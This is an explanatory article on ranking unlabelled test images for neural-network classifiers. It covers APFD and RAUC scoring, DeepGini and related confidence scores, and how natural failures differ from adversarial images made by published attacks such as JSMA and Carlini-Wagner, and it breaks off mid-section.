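# Adversarial and Naturally Hard Images in Test Prioritisation for Deep Neural Networks

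## How test images are ranked before anyone labels them

Test prioritisation ranks test inputs that nobody has yet labelled with the right answer, so that people first label the ones a neural network is most likely to get wrong. The idea comes from conventional software testing, where engineers have for decades moved the tests most likely to fail to the front of the test suite. Much of the research on prioritisation for neural networks concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture a class from a fixed list, such as "truck", "cat" or "the digit 7".

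To find a classifier's mistakes, a tester must compare its answers with correct labels, which people assign by looking at the images. If the tester has ten thousand images but can pay for only five hundred labels, the number of mistakes found depends heavily on which images they choose.

### What the network puts out

An image classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them and passes the results through a simple function. Training sets the weights, using a large stock of images with known classes. At the end of the stack stands one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities:

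$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the raw scores for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network predicts "cat", and its confidence, the probability of the predicted class, is 0.665.

Softmax makes the numbers positive and makes them add up to one for any picture, even one with no animal in it. The formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.665 are right about two times in three. Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) warn of this in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* and give the extreme example of a slightly altered image that looks like an ostrich to any human but that a network can classify as a panda with 99% confidence.

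The layers between a network's input and output are its hidden layers, and the numbers they produce are activations. An image's feature vector is the list of activations it produces in one hidden layer. Researchers usually use the last hidden layer. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this too, and also scales every vector to length one. Late layers respond to higher-level properties than early ones, so two images that the network treats alike tend to have feature vectors close together. A tester can therefore use the distance between feature vectors to measure how far a new image lies from the training images.

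The feature vector is also much longer than the list of probabilities. In the handwritten-digit experiments in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022), the vector has 1,600 entries, while the list has ten, one per digit.

Running an image through the network once gives a tester both the probabilities and the feature vector without any label, and it takes little computation. In *DeepGini*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) ranked 10,000 digit images in 0.45 seconds using the score the paper is named after, which is high when the probabilities are spread over several classes.

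### Why labels are the scarce part

Feng and colleagues use ImageNet to show how much work labelling takes. It contains millions of photographs in more than 20,000 categories, and over 49,000 workers from 167 countries spent about nine years labelling it. Accuracy requires more work, because several annotators typically check one another's labels. In fields such as medical diagnosis, Li and colleagues note, the annotators also have to be specialists. A tester can't easily hand the job to another program either because, as Byun and colleagues observe, if software could already supply the right answers, the network would be unnecessary.

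A deployed system records new images all day, and automatic generators can make as many as a tester wants. Weiss and Tonella point out that these inputs are unlabelled, so labelling is the main cost of a generated test.

Ranking aims to get the most out of whatever labelling is done. According to Feng and colleagues, if labelling stops at an arbitrary point, the labellers should already have seen as many of the network's mistakes as possible. Selection instead picks a fixed number of images and discards the rest. Anyone with a ranking can make a selection by keeping only the top images.

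When to stop labelling depends on the cost of a label and the value of a discovered mistake, which Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) call $c$ and $v$ in *AdaStop*. Labelling the next image is worthwhile as long as the chance that the network got it wrong exceeds $c/v$. If a label costs one dollar and a discovered mistake is worth twenty dollars, the break-even chance is 5%.

They tried the rule on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with a network that misclassifies 1,196 of the 10,000 test images. The first 2,348 images in the DeepGini ordering contained 945 of the mistakes, or 79%. A random draw of the same size would contain about 281. Stopping there gave a net value of $16,552 at the prices above, compared with $13,920 for labelling everything.

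The saving is more convincing than the exact stopping point. Labelling stops when the rate of mistakes among the last 20 labels falls below 5%, which requires 20 correct predictions in a row. With a window of ten, labelling stopped after 6.5% of the images, with only 30% of the mistakes found. Even in the better run, 251 mistakes remained, all on images whose predicted probabilities suggested less doubt than those of the images already labelled.

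Some teams use the ranking to choose images for retraining. Weiss and Tonella explain that the most useful image to add to the training data is then one of a kind the earlier data lacked, whether or not the network misclassified it.

### What counts as a failure

A failure, which many papers call a fault, is an input that the network under test misclassifies, whatever the cause. If $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $y$ the true one, $x$ is a failure when $f(x) \neq y$, but the images must be ranked without access to $y$. An image that is a failure for one network may be classified correctly by another. Weiss and Tonella distinguish these model failures from system failures, because the software around the network can sometimes compensate for a wrong prediction.

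The definition of a failure doesn't depend on how the image was produced. *ActGraph* (Chen, Ge and Zheng, 2022) shows two handwritten sevens that the same small network reads as nines. One is an unmodified image from the test data, a natural failure (the paper's term is "false positive"). The other is an adversarial image, made with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the network's responses to search for a change that makes the network get the image wrong. Both count as failures under the definition, which leaves open why a tester would need to tell them apart.

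A score that finds adversarial images may miss naturally hard ones, and vice versa. The Carlini-Wagner attack can alter an image of a seven so that the network is highly confident in the wrong class, and a ranking that starts with the least confident predictions may then put that image near the end. An unaltered but hard-to-classify seven may have a feature vector that sits among those of real nines, so a ranking that starts with the most unusual feature vectors may put it near the end. Chen and colleagues make both arguments. The two kinds of image may also need different remedies, since training on more examples of odd sevens need not stop an attacker.

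### Scoring a ranking with APFD

To compare rankings, researchers take a test set whose labels they already have, hide the labels from the ranking method, and then check where in the list the failures ended up. The usual measure is the average percentage of fault detection, or APFD. For $N$ images with $M$ failures at ranks $o_1, \dots, o_M$,

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

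If a ranking of ten images puts the three failures at ranks 1, 3 and 6, those ranks add up to 10 and APFD is $1 - 10/30 + 1/20 = 0.717$. The best possible ranking puts the failures at ranks 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, and scores $1 - 6/30 + 1/20 = 0.85$.

The ceiling has a simple general form. In a perfect ranking the failures occupy ranks 1 to $M$, and those ranks add up to $M(M+1)/2$. Putting that sum into the formula gives

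$$\text{APFD}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{M+1}{2N} + \frac{1}{2N} = 1 - \frac{M}{2N}$$

The worst possible ranking, with every failure at the end, scores $M/(2N)$ by the same kind of sum. In a random order each failure has an average rank of $(N+1)/2$, so the ranks add up to $M(N+1)/2$ on average, and the average score is

$$1 - \frac{N+1}{2N} + \frac{1}{2N} = \frac{1}{2}$$

A random ranking has an APFD of 0.5 on average, whatever the failure rate, but the highest possible score falls as failures become more common. A perfect ranking scores 0.995 if 1% of the images are failures and 0.75 if half of them are. Raw APFD values are therefore not directly comparable between test sets with different failure rates.

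Feng and colleagues deal with this by rescaling, so that the worst possible ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. A random ranking still averages 0.5, and the ten-image example rises from 0.717 to 0.810. Li and colleagues give the unscaled formula, and their figures for four unmodified image sets show that whether to rescale can change a conclusion. The table lists their APFD for the DeepGini score, along with ceilings and rescaled values calculated from the accuracies they report.

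| Test set | Failure rate | Ceiling | Reported APFD | Rescaled APFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 19.7% | 0.902 | 0.772 | 0.838 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.5% | 0.962 | 0.837 | 0.864 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.6% | 0.977 | 0.887 | 0.906 |
| ImageNet-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 11.2% | 0.944 | 0.869 | 0.916 |

The score does best on the house-number images in the reported figures, but on ImageNet-100 after rescaling. The network makes more mistakes on ImageNet-100, and the highest achievable result there is lower.

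The chance level also helps in spotting odd results. Feng and colleagues report an APFD of 0.023 for a ranking by "top-k neuron coverage", a measure of how many of a network's most active neurons a set of tests has reached. After about 1% of the images have been ranked, none of the rest adds coverage, and if the rest followed in random order, the score would be close to 0.5. A score of 0.023 means that nearly all the failures were ranked near the end, and the coverage measure is unlikely to be the cause. The paper's broader finding, that DeepGini beats coverage, does not depend on this number. Weiss and Tonella confirmed it by repeating the comparison with 100 separately trained networks.

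### Scoring the top of the list with RAUC-n

APFD takes in the whole list, and a tester with money for a hundred labels never gets that far. RAUC-n looks only at the first $n$ images. Let $c_i$ be the number of failures among the first $i$ images. Plotted against $i$, these counts make a rising curve, and RAUC-n divides the area under its first $n$ points by the area for a perfect ranking:

$$\text{RAUC-}n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(i, M)}$$

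In the ten-image example, the counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, which add up to 23. For a perfect ranking, they are 1, 2, 3 and then stay at 3, which adds up to 27. RAUC over the whole list is the ratio of these sums, 23/27, or 0.852. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the perfect area in closed form as $NM + (M - M^2)/2$, which is also 27 for $N = 10$ and $M = 3$.

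Computing RAUC over only the first few images can distinguish rankings that have the same APFD. Failures at ranks 1, 3 and 6 add up to 10, as do failures at ranks 2, 3 and 5, so both orderings have an APFD of 0.717 and the same full-length RAUC. Over the first three images, the first ordering scores 4/6 and the second 3/6. Chen and colleagues treat RAUC-100 as more important than RAUC over the full list because most testers have the budget to label only a few images.

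Papers define APFD differently. Byun and colleagues, for example, use the full-list area ratio and call it a slight modification of APFD. Papers can therefore report an "APFD" of 0.717, 0.810 or 0.852 for the same ranking of ten images, depending on which definition they use.

Dividing by the perfect area makes the maximum RAUC 1 for every test set, but the RAUC of a random order still depends on the failure rate $r = M/N$. In a random order the average of $c_i$ is $iM/N$, so over a long list RAUC is about $1/(2 - r)$.

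Liu and colleagues' results for random orderings closely match the formula. On handwritten digits, where their network fails on 1.1% of the images, the formula gives 0.503 and they measured 0.513. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and a 45% failure rate, the formula gives 0.646 and they measured 0.650. On an adversarial version of TinyImageNet, random order reached 0.915, which implies that about nine images in ten were failures. DeepGini scored 0.938 on that set, barely better than random order. It scored 0.983 on the digits, which is nearly all the way from random order to a perfect ordering.

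The chance level depends even more strongly on the failure rate at the top of the list, where the chance level of RAUC-n equals the failure rate as long as $n$ is no larger than the number of failures. This affects comparisons between natural and adversarial images, because experimenters often choose how many adversarial failures to include. Chen and colleagues built their adversarial test sets with 2,000 failures among 10,000 images, so a random order has an average RAUC-100 of 0.20 on each of them. Their unmodified digit set has only about 80 failures in 10,000 images, and the average there is less than 0.01.

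## Adversarial images, hard natural images, and the cases between them

Experimenters make adversarial failures themselves, but they have to find natural ones.

### Errors that nobody engineered

A natural failure is an unmodified image that the network misclassifies. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked through tens of thousands of photographs that fooled a common type of network and described some recurring causes. Networks sometimes rely on the background, associating snow with shovels and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, or on colour and texture more than shape. For one swimming alligator, the predicted class changed erratically from frame to frame, and the wrong predictions included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

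A transformed image has been rotated, shifted or flipped without reference to the network. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested a network that classifies 92.62% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accuracy fell to 75.36% when they rotated each image by a random angle of up to 30 degrees either way, to 88.54% with a random shift of up to three pixels, and to 60.93% with both. The angle has to be limited because a large enough rotation can change the right answer, as when a six turned upside down becomes a nine.

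A corrupted image is one degraded by blur, noise, weather or compression, again without reference to the network. The standard collection, ImageNet-C, consists of ImageNet photographs with 15 types of corruption at five severities each, as described in *RobustART* (2021). Corruption that a person would hardly notice can change a network's answer. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows a noisy photograph that a network classified as a space shuttle with 99% confidence. After JPEG compression, the network classified the same picture as a submarine with 52% confidence. Across all the photographs with the heaviest noise, adding compression cut the network's accuracy from 57% to 10%.

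Some images are so ambiguous that even a careful person couldn't settle on one class. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) shows the handwritten digits for which the predicted class has the smallest lead over the next one, and a few of them could be either of two digits. It's hard to call a mistake on such a digit a failure, since the true class $y$ is in doubt. Nearly equal probabilities for two classes don't show that an image is ambiguous, because a network can produce them for a picture that any person would classify at once. Photographs with two objects in them also lack a single right answer. Hendrycks and colleagues had graduate students memorise several hundred classes so that they could remove such pictures by hand.

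The kinds overlap, as when a blurred photograph is also tilted.

### Searching for a change that causes an error

An image is adversarial because of how it was made. An attacker runs a search that repeatedly alters the image, using the network's responses to choose the next change, until the network gives a wrong answer. The attacker may accept any wrong class or seek a particular one, called the target. The attacker also wants the overall change to be small, which requires a way to measure its size.

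*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three measures of how much an altered image differs from the original. $L_0$ is the number of altered pixels, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white gives a value of 1 on all three. Making 100 pixels brighter by 0.1 each gives an $L_0$ of 100, an $L_2$ of 1 and an $L_\infty$ of 0.1. An attack that keeps one measure low can therefore have a high value on another, and images altered under different measures look different.

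### JSMA: a few pixels, pushed to the limit

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which is designed to change as few pixels as possible. Carlini and Wagner described its steps.

The attack first computes the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one entry for each pair of class and pixel. The entry $\partial z_j / \partial x_i$ is how fast the raw score of class $j$ rises as pixel $i$ gets brighter. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit and ten classes, the table has 7,840 entries.

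From the Jacobian the attack builds a saliency map, a score for how useful it would be to change particular pixels. For a target class $t$ and a pair of pixels $p$ and $q$, it adds up the effect on the target and the effect on all other classes:

$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

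The pair scores $-\alpha_{pq}\,\beta_{pq}$ if $\alpha_{pq}$ is positive and $\beta_{pq}$ is negative, and zero otherwise. For example, a pair with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = -2$ scores 6, and a pair with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = -1$ scores 5. A pair with $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 5$ has the strongest effect on the target of the three, but it scores zero because brightening it would also raise the outputs for the other classes.

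JSMA takes the pair with the highest score and sets both pixels to maximum or minimum brightness. Then it recomputes the Jacobian for the altered image and chooses another pair. It stops when the network predicts the target class or when the number of altered pixels passes a limit.

JSMA is greedy, since each step takes the pair of pixels that looks best. It also gives all non-target classes the same weight. Carlini and Wagner point out that JSMA won't brighten a pixel that raises the target's score by 10 if the pixel also raises the least likely class's score by 15, even though that class has no chance of being predicted.

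*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) reports that the original JSMA succeeded 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the input values on average, which would be about 32 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit. When Carlini and Wagner ran JSMA on digits with randomly chosen targets, it changed 56 pixels on average, while their own attack, which also limits the number of changed pixels, needed 16. JSMA is impractical for large images. On an ImageNet photograph at the resolution they used, checking every pair of values would take about $2^{36}$ operations, or 69 billion, for each step. Choosing single pixels would take less computation, but the success rate then falls dramatically.

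### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner wrote an attack for each of the three measures. The $L_2$ version looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The distortion term, $\|\delta\|_2^2$, grows with the size of the change. The logit-margin term, $f$, measures how far the logit (raw score) of the target class $t$ is below the highest logit among the other classes, and it can't fall below $-\kappa$.

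In the earlier example, the raw scores for "cat", "dog" and "fox" were 2, 1 and 0. If the target is "fox" and $\kappa$ is 0, the margin term starts at 2, falls to 0 as the gap between "cat" and "fox" closes, and stays at 0 when "fox" scores higher. The search can then improve only by making the change smaller, so the best solution is where the two scores are equal. With $\kappa = 5$, the margin term keeps falling until "fox" leads by 5.

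The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it's too small, the search leaves the image unchanged, and if it's too large, the search changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner approximate the smallest value that works with 20 rounds of binary search, each using 10,000 steps of gradient descent. They also express each pixel as a function whose output always stays within the permitted brightness range. At the end, they round every pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. Rounding can weaken the attack, so they then repair it with a pixel-by-pixel search.

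The attack succeeded on every image tested. With randomly chosen target classes, the average $L_2$ distance was 1.76 for digits and 0.33 for CIFAR-10. Changing three pixels from black to white would give a distance of about 1.76, but the attack can spread the change over many pixels. Almost all the altered digits were visually indistinguishable from the originals.

### How confident the error is depends on kappa

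It's possible to work out how confident the network will be in the wrong class. Dividing the softmax formula through by the target's own term gives

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{-(z_t - z_i)}}$$

If the target leads the runner-up by exactly $\kappa$, the confidence is lowest when all the other classes are level with the runner-up, and highest when all but the runner-up are negligible. For $C$ classes,

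$$\frac{1}{1 + (C-1)e^{-\kappa}} \;\le\; p_t \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa}}$$

For ten classes the formula gives these ranges:

| $\kappa$ | Lowest confidence in the wrong class | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 45% | 88% |
| 5 | 94.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 99.995% |

At $\kappa = 0$ the altered image sits on or just past the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible images where the predicted class changes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a slight further change may undo the attack. By $\kappa = 5$ the network assigns the wrong class a probability close to 1.

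The high confidence that Chen and colleagues warn of therefore depends on a setting, $\kappa$. Carlini and Wagner set it to 0 for their main experiments, which produces images that the network misclassifies by a very small margin. They raised it, up to 40, to test whether adversarial images made against one network would also fool another. On digits, the success rate against a second network rose steadily and came close to 100% at $\kappa = 20$. A result about "Carlini-Wagner images" is therefore hard to interpret without the value of $\kappa$, especially when a ranking starts with the least confident predictions.

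Ford and colleagues altered a CIFAR-10 image using projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's error. At a distance of 0.12 from the original image, the network gave the wrong class with 61.4% confidence. Moving another 0.07 in the same direction raised that confidence to 99%. This is a single image, but it suggests that an attack only has to move an image slightly further to turn a low-confidence error into a high-confidence one.

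*CAAD 2018* (2018) gives a version of $f$ for an attacker who will accept any wrong class. It requires the highest-scoring wrong class to lead the true class by $\kappa$. This guarantee is weaker because two wrong classes can still have equal scores, so a large $\kappa$ rules out the true class but does not guarantee confidence above 50%.

### A rotation at the worst angle

Engstrom and colleagues also tried 31 evenly spaced rotations of each CIFAR-10 image and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every rotation correctly. Accuracy fell to 24.71%, compared with 75.36% for one random angle. The resulting images are adversarial because the procedure uses the network's responses to find an error, although a tilted camera could have taken any of them.

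They also tried an intermediate procedure that draws $k$ random combinations of rotation and shift and keeps the one on which the network performs worst. One random draw left accuracy at 60.93%, the worst of ten at 20.13%, and a full grid of 775 combinations at 2.80%. If every image were equally easy to fool, ten draws would have left accuracy below 1%. Errors therefore cluster on certain images, and the search mostly exposes a weakness that random rotations would also sometimes reveal.

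*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) calls a single random draw the most naive kind of "adversarial" example, since it is the case $k = 1$ of a search over $k$ draws. If adversarial images are defined by search, they begin at $k = 2$, where there are first two network responses to compare. This distinction is clear from the procedure but not from the images, since a photograph turned by 17 degrees has the same pixels whether a random number or a search picked the angle.

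Requiring an adversarial search to use gradients, as JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack do, would not help. On the combined turns and shifts, a gradient search left accuracy at 62.69%, no better than a single random draw. The search gets stuck because the error rises and falls irregularly with the angle. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) reports the same for simulated camera roll on an aircraft. A gradient attack failed to beat random search, and a method that samples the whole range of angles degraded performance the most.

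### Photographs chosen because networks fail on them

Hendrycks and colleagues searched through photographs instead of altering them. They downloaded pictures from sites where users had already named the subject and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network. They discarded every picture that either version classified correctly on any of ten crops, or for which either version gave the correct class a probability above 15%. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. They then limited how often any one confusion could appear, which left 1,452, and people picked 80 clear ones from these by hand. The full collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs.

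A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of the collection correctly, while people classified about 90% correctly. The paper's title calls these images natural adversarial examples. The paper also quotes a definition of adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed" to cause a mistake. Someone did select these images with that intention, but nobody altered their pixels, so by the definition used here they are natural failures, collected with a heavy bias towards hard ones.

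Their behaviour supports that classification. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with the correct labels, is the standard defence against small pixel changes. On ImageNet-A, an adversarially trained network scored 1.68%, slightly worse than the ordinary network.

The original account of the filter only sets a maximum probability for the correct class. It sets no minimum for the wrong one, so an image could be included even if the network spread its probability thinly over many wrong classes. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) muddles this detail by saying that the collectors also deleted images that the network misclassified with low confidence.

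### Attacks that fail, and attacks that show

Adversarial attacks can fail. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that shifts all pixels at once, produced a randomly chosen target class for only 42% of digits. The network may still correctly classify an image altered by an unsuccessful attack.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *A Noise-Sensitivity-Analysis-Based Test Prioritization Technique for Deep Neural Networks*, call any image with added noise an adversarial example and reserve "effective" for one that fools the network. To illustrate, they inverted randomly chosen blocks of two by two pixels in two handwritten digits, 50 times each, and fooled the network 8 times with one digit and 5 times with the other. Those are corrupted images in the sense used here, because no search was involved. In their main experiment, an evolutionary algorithm searched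 for the pixels to change, but the paper calls both kinds of image adversarial examples.

An adversarial attack can also succeed without changing the image. Carlini and Wagner observe that if a network is right 80% of the time and the attacker accepts any wrong class, the attack needs no change for the 20% of images that the network already misclassifies. These images are natural failures, but they would be labelled adversarial. To keep the two kinds separate, an experimenter has to attack only images that the network initially classifies correctly, as Carlini and Wagner did on ImageNet.

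Other attacks leave visible changes. Carlini and Wagner describe the results of their attack that minimises the number of changed pixels as visually noticeable, and JSMA changed more than three times as many pixels in digit images on average and turned them black or white. Engstrom and colleagues define an adversarial example as an image that changes the network's answer and still looks similar to the original, so they would exclude one with obvious damage. A definition by search does not require this similarity, so a seven with scattered white dots is adversarial and is also a failure, provided that people still read it as a seven.

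An adversarial attack can change an image so much that its original label no longer applies. When Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on an all-black image, some of the results were recognisable as the target digits 0, 2, 3 and 5. A network that classifies such an image as the target digit hasn't made a mistake. It's reasonable to keep the original image's label after a small change, but after a large one the human label has to come from the altered image.

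### The argument that noise errors and adversarial errors share a boundary

Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial images need no explanation of their own, because the errors that networks make on randomly noisy images already imply them. The argument has four steps:

1. Networks misclassify some proportion of the noisy copies of an image that they classify correctly when it's clean.
2. Near the image, the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat.
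3. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary that catches even a small proportion of the noisy copies must pass very close to the clean image.
4. A search for the smallest harmful change will therefore find an error at about that distance.

There is little doubt that networks make errors on noisy images. Even a network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images classified only 77.5% of noisy test images correctly, though it reached 99.9% on the training images.

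The step from noise to distance is geometry. Suppose the noise adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of $n$ pixel values. The part of the noise that points straight at the boundary is then also normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions there are. If the boundary lies at distance $d$, a noisy copy crosses it with probability $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

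$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is 0.23. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. Random noise of that length causes an error one time in a hundred, but a change of length 0.23 can cause one if it is in the right direction.

Real boundaries aren't exactly flat, so Ford and colleagues tested whether they are roughly flat. For each test image, they found the noise level that produces a 1% error rate and then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda were classified as "miniature poodle" at $\sigma = 0.08$. The formula predicts an error at distance 0.246, and the search found a "miniature poodle" error at 0.189.

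A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the need to assume that the error region has a flat boundary. Among all error regions that contain a given proportion $\mu$ of the noisy copies, one with a flat boundary keeps the copies as far from an error as possible. So for an error rate below one half, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the network. This bound applies to the noisy copies and doesn't prove that the clean image is close to an error.

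Training experiments provide further support. Adversarial training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise from 62.8% to 81.8%, and training on random noise gave some protection against adversarial changes.

Several of the paper's results limit the conclusion. For the same panda, an attack that could choose any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024, about ten times closer than the formula predicts for the poodle. The nearest boundary was therefore not the one the noise had revealed. Elsewhere, the adversarial error and the random error belong to different classes, and one two-dimensional slice through a clean image and two random errors shows no boundary close to the clean image.

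The results on handwritten digits are a clearer exception. An adversarially trained network resisted small pixel changes, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues explain that this network violates the flatness assumption, apparently because it has learned to turn each pixel into plain black or white.

The link also doesn't extend to every corruption. The adversarial training that helped so much with speckle noise lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy in fog from 90.4% to 72.7%. Adversarial training didn't help with rotation either. Engstrom and colleagues found that a network trained to resist small pixel changes correctly classified 20.98% of CIFAR-10 images at their worst angles, compared with 24.71% for an ordinary network.

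The evidence is thinnest for unmodified photographs. Ford and colleagues show a slice of image space in which an ordinary test error and an adversarial image lie in one connected region that the network labels "elephant". That region presumably includes pictures of real elephants too, so sharing it is weak evidence that the two errors are related. Adversarial training didn't help on ImageNet-A, which is evidence against a link. Ford and colleagues' argument explains well why small adversarial changes exist for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks they tested, but it doesn't establish that natural failures and adversarial images are the same thing.

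### Origin, look and effect

People who call an image adversarial may have in mind where it came from, how it looks to a person, or what it does to the network. The three often go together for a Carlini-Wagner image with a large $\kappa$, which comes from a search, can look unchanged and produces a confident error. Other images separate them:

| Image | Origin | Look to a person | Effect on the network |
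|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner digit, $\kappa = 0$ | Search over pixels | Almost always unchanged | Wrong class barely ahead |
| Successful JSMA digit | Search over pixels | Scattered black or white pixels | Target class predicted, with no set margin |
| CIFAR-10 image at its worst angle | Search over angles | An ordinary tilted picture | Wrong class |
| Noisy space shuttle after JPEG compression | No search | Hard to tell from the uncompressed version | From 99% "space shuttle" to 52% "submarine" |
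| ImageNet-A photograph | No change, but chosen by its effect | Clear to most people | Wrong class, with at most 15% for the right one |
| Ambiguous handwritten digit | No change | Could be either of two digits | Two classes nearly level |

Defining adversarial images by their appearance would include the compressed space shuttle, because a barely visible change altered the network's prediction, but exclude a JSMA digit with visible spots. Defining them by their effect on the network would group the Carlini-Wagner digit made with $\kappa = 0$ with the ambiguous digit, because the network scores its top two classes almost equally in both. It would also separate images made by the same attack according to the value of $\kappa$.

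Classifying images by origin gives the most consistent answers, and origin matters most to someone who wants to know whether an attacker is at work. But it's also the only one of these properties that the image itself may not reveal. In the panda example, Ford and colleagues saw only one difference between the adversarial error and the other errors around it, which was its closeness to the clean image. A tester who has only the altered image can't measure that distance. Their slices show pixel space, so they don't rule out other traces of the search in the hidden layers. Experimenters record the origin of every test image as they build the set, but images from a deployed camera come without that record.

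## Two signals for ranking: low confidence and distance from the training data

A tester who doesn't know where an image came from can still rank it by its class probabilities or its feature vector. Scores based on the probabilities rank an image early when the network gives similar probabilities to two or more classes, while scores based on the feature vector do so when the image lies far from the training images.

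### DeepGini, entropy and margin

Feng and colleagues define DeepGini as one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities:

$$\xi = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i^2$$

DeepGini's score can be explained with a bag of shapes. Suppose we draw a shape at random, put it back, and draw again. If half the shapes are triangles and half are circles, the two draws match half the time. If 90% are triangles and the rest are circles, they match $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time. DeepGini treats the class probabilities as the proportions of shapes in the bag and gives the chance that two draws differ, which is 0.5 for the evenly mixed bag and 0.18 for the bag with mostly triangles.

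The score reaches its maximum of $1 - 1/C$ when all $C$ classes have the same probability. This maximum is 0.5 with two classes and 0.9 with ten. An image scores higher when the probability is spread over more classes, so probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) give 0.5, while (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) give 0.66. A confident prediction of (0.99, 0.01) gives about 0.02.

Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, is also highest when all classes are equally probable. Feng and colleagues call it almost equivalent to DeepGini but prefer DeepGini's squares because they need no logarithms. *FAST* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes two simpler scores. MaxP is the highest class probability, and the margin is the gap between the two highest. Either ranking starts with the lowest values.

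With two classes, all four scores produce the same order. With three or more they can disagree, as these calculated examples show:

| Probabilities | Confidence | Margin | DeepGini | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.660 | 1.089 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.480 | 0.673 |
| (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.465 | 0.819 |
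| (0.99, 0.01, 0) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.056 |

Ranking by margin puts the two-way tie first, while the other three rankings start with the image whose probability is split among three classes. Entropy moves the fourth row up to second place because it gives more weight to small probabilities.

If the network's probabilities are accurate, its chance of a mistake is one minus its confidence, because it always picks the most likely class. DeepGini can rank images differently. Probabilities of (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) mean a 38% chance of a mistake and (0.6, 0.4, 0) a 40% chance, but DeepGini ranks the first image higher, with a score of 0.54 against 0.48. This difference is small, and inaccurate probabilities are a bigger problem. Chen, Sun and colleagues attribute overconfidence to causes such as the network's capacity and a shortage of training data.

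### Where adversarial images land in a confidence ranking

The position of a Carlini-Wagner image in a DeepGini ranking depends on $\kappa$, the lead that the wrong class must reach in the attack. The analysis below is inferred from the formulas, not from experiments, and assumes that the attack stops as soon as the wrong class reaches that lead.

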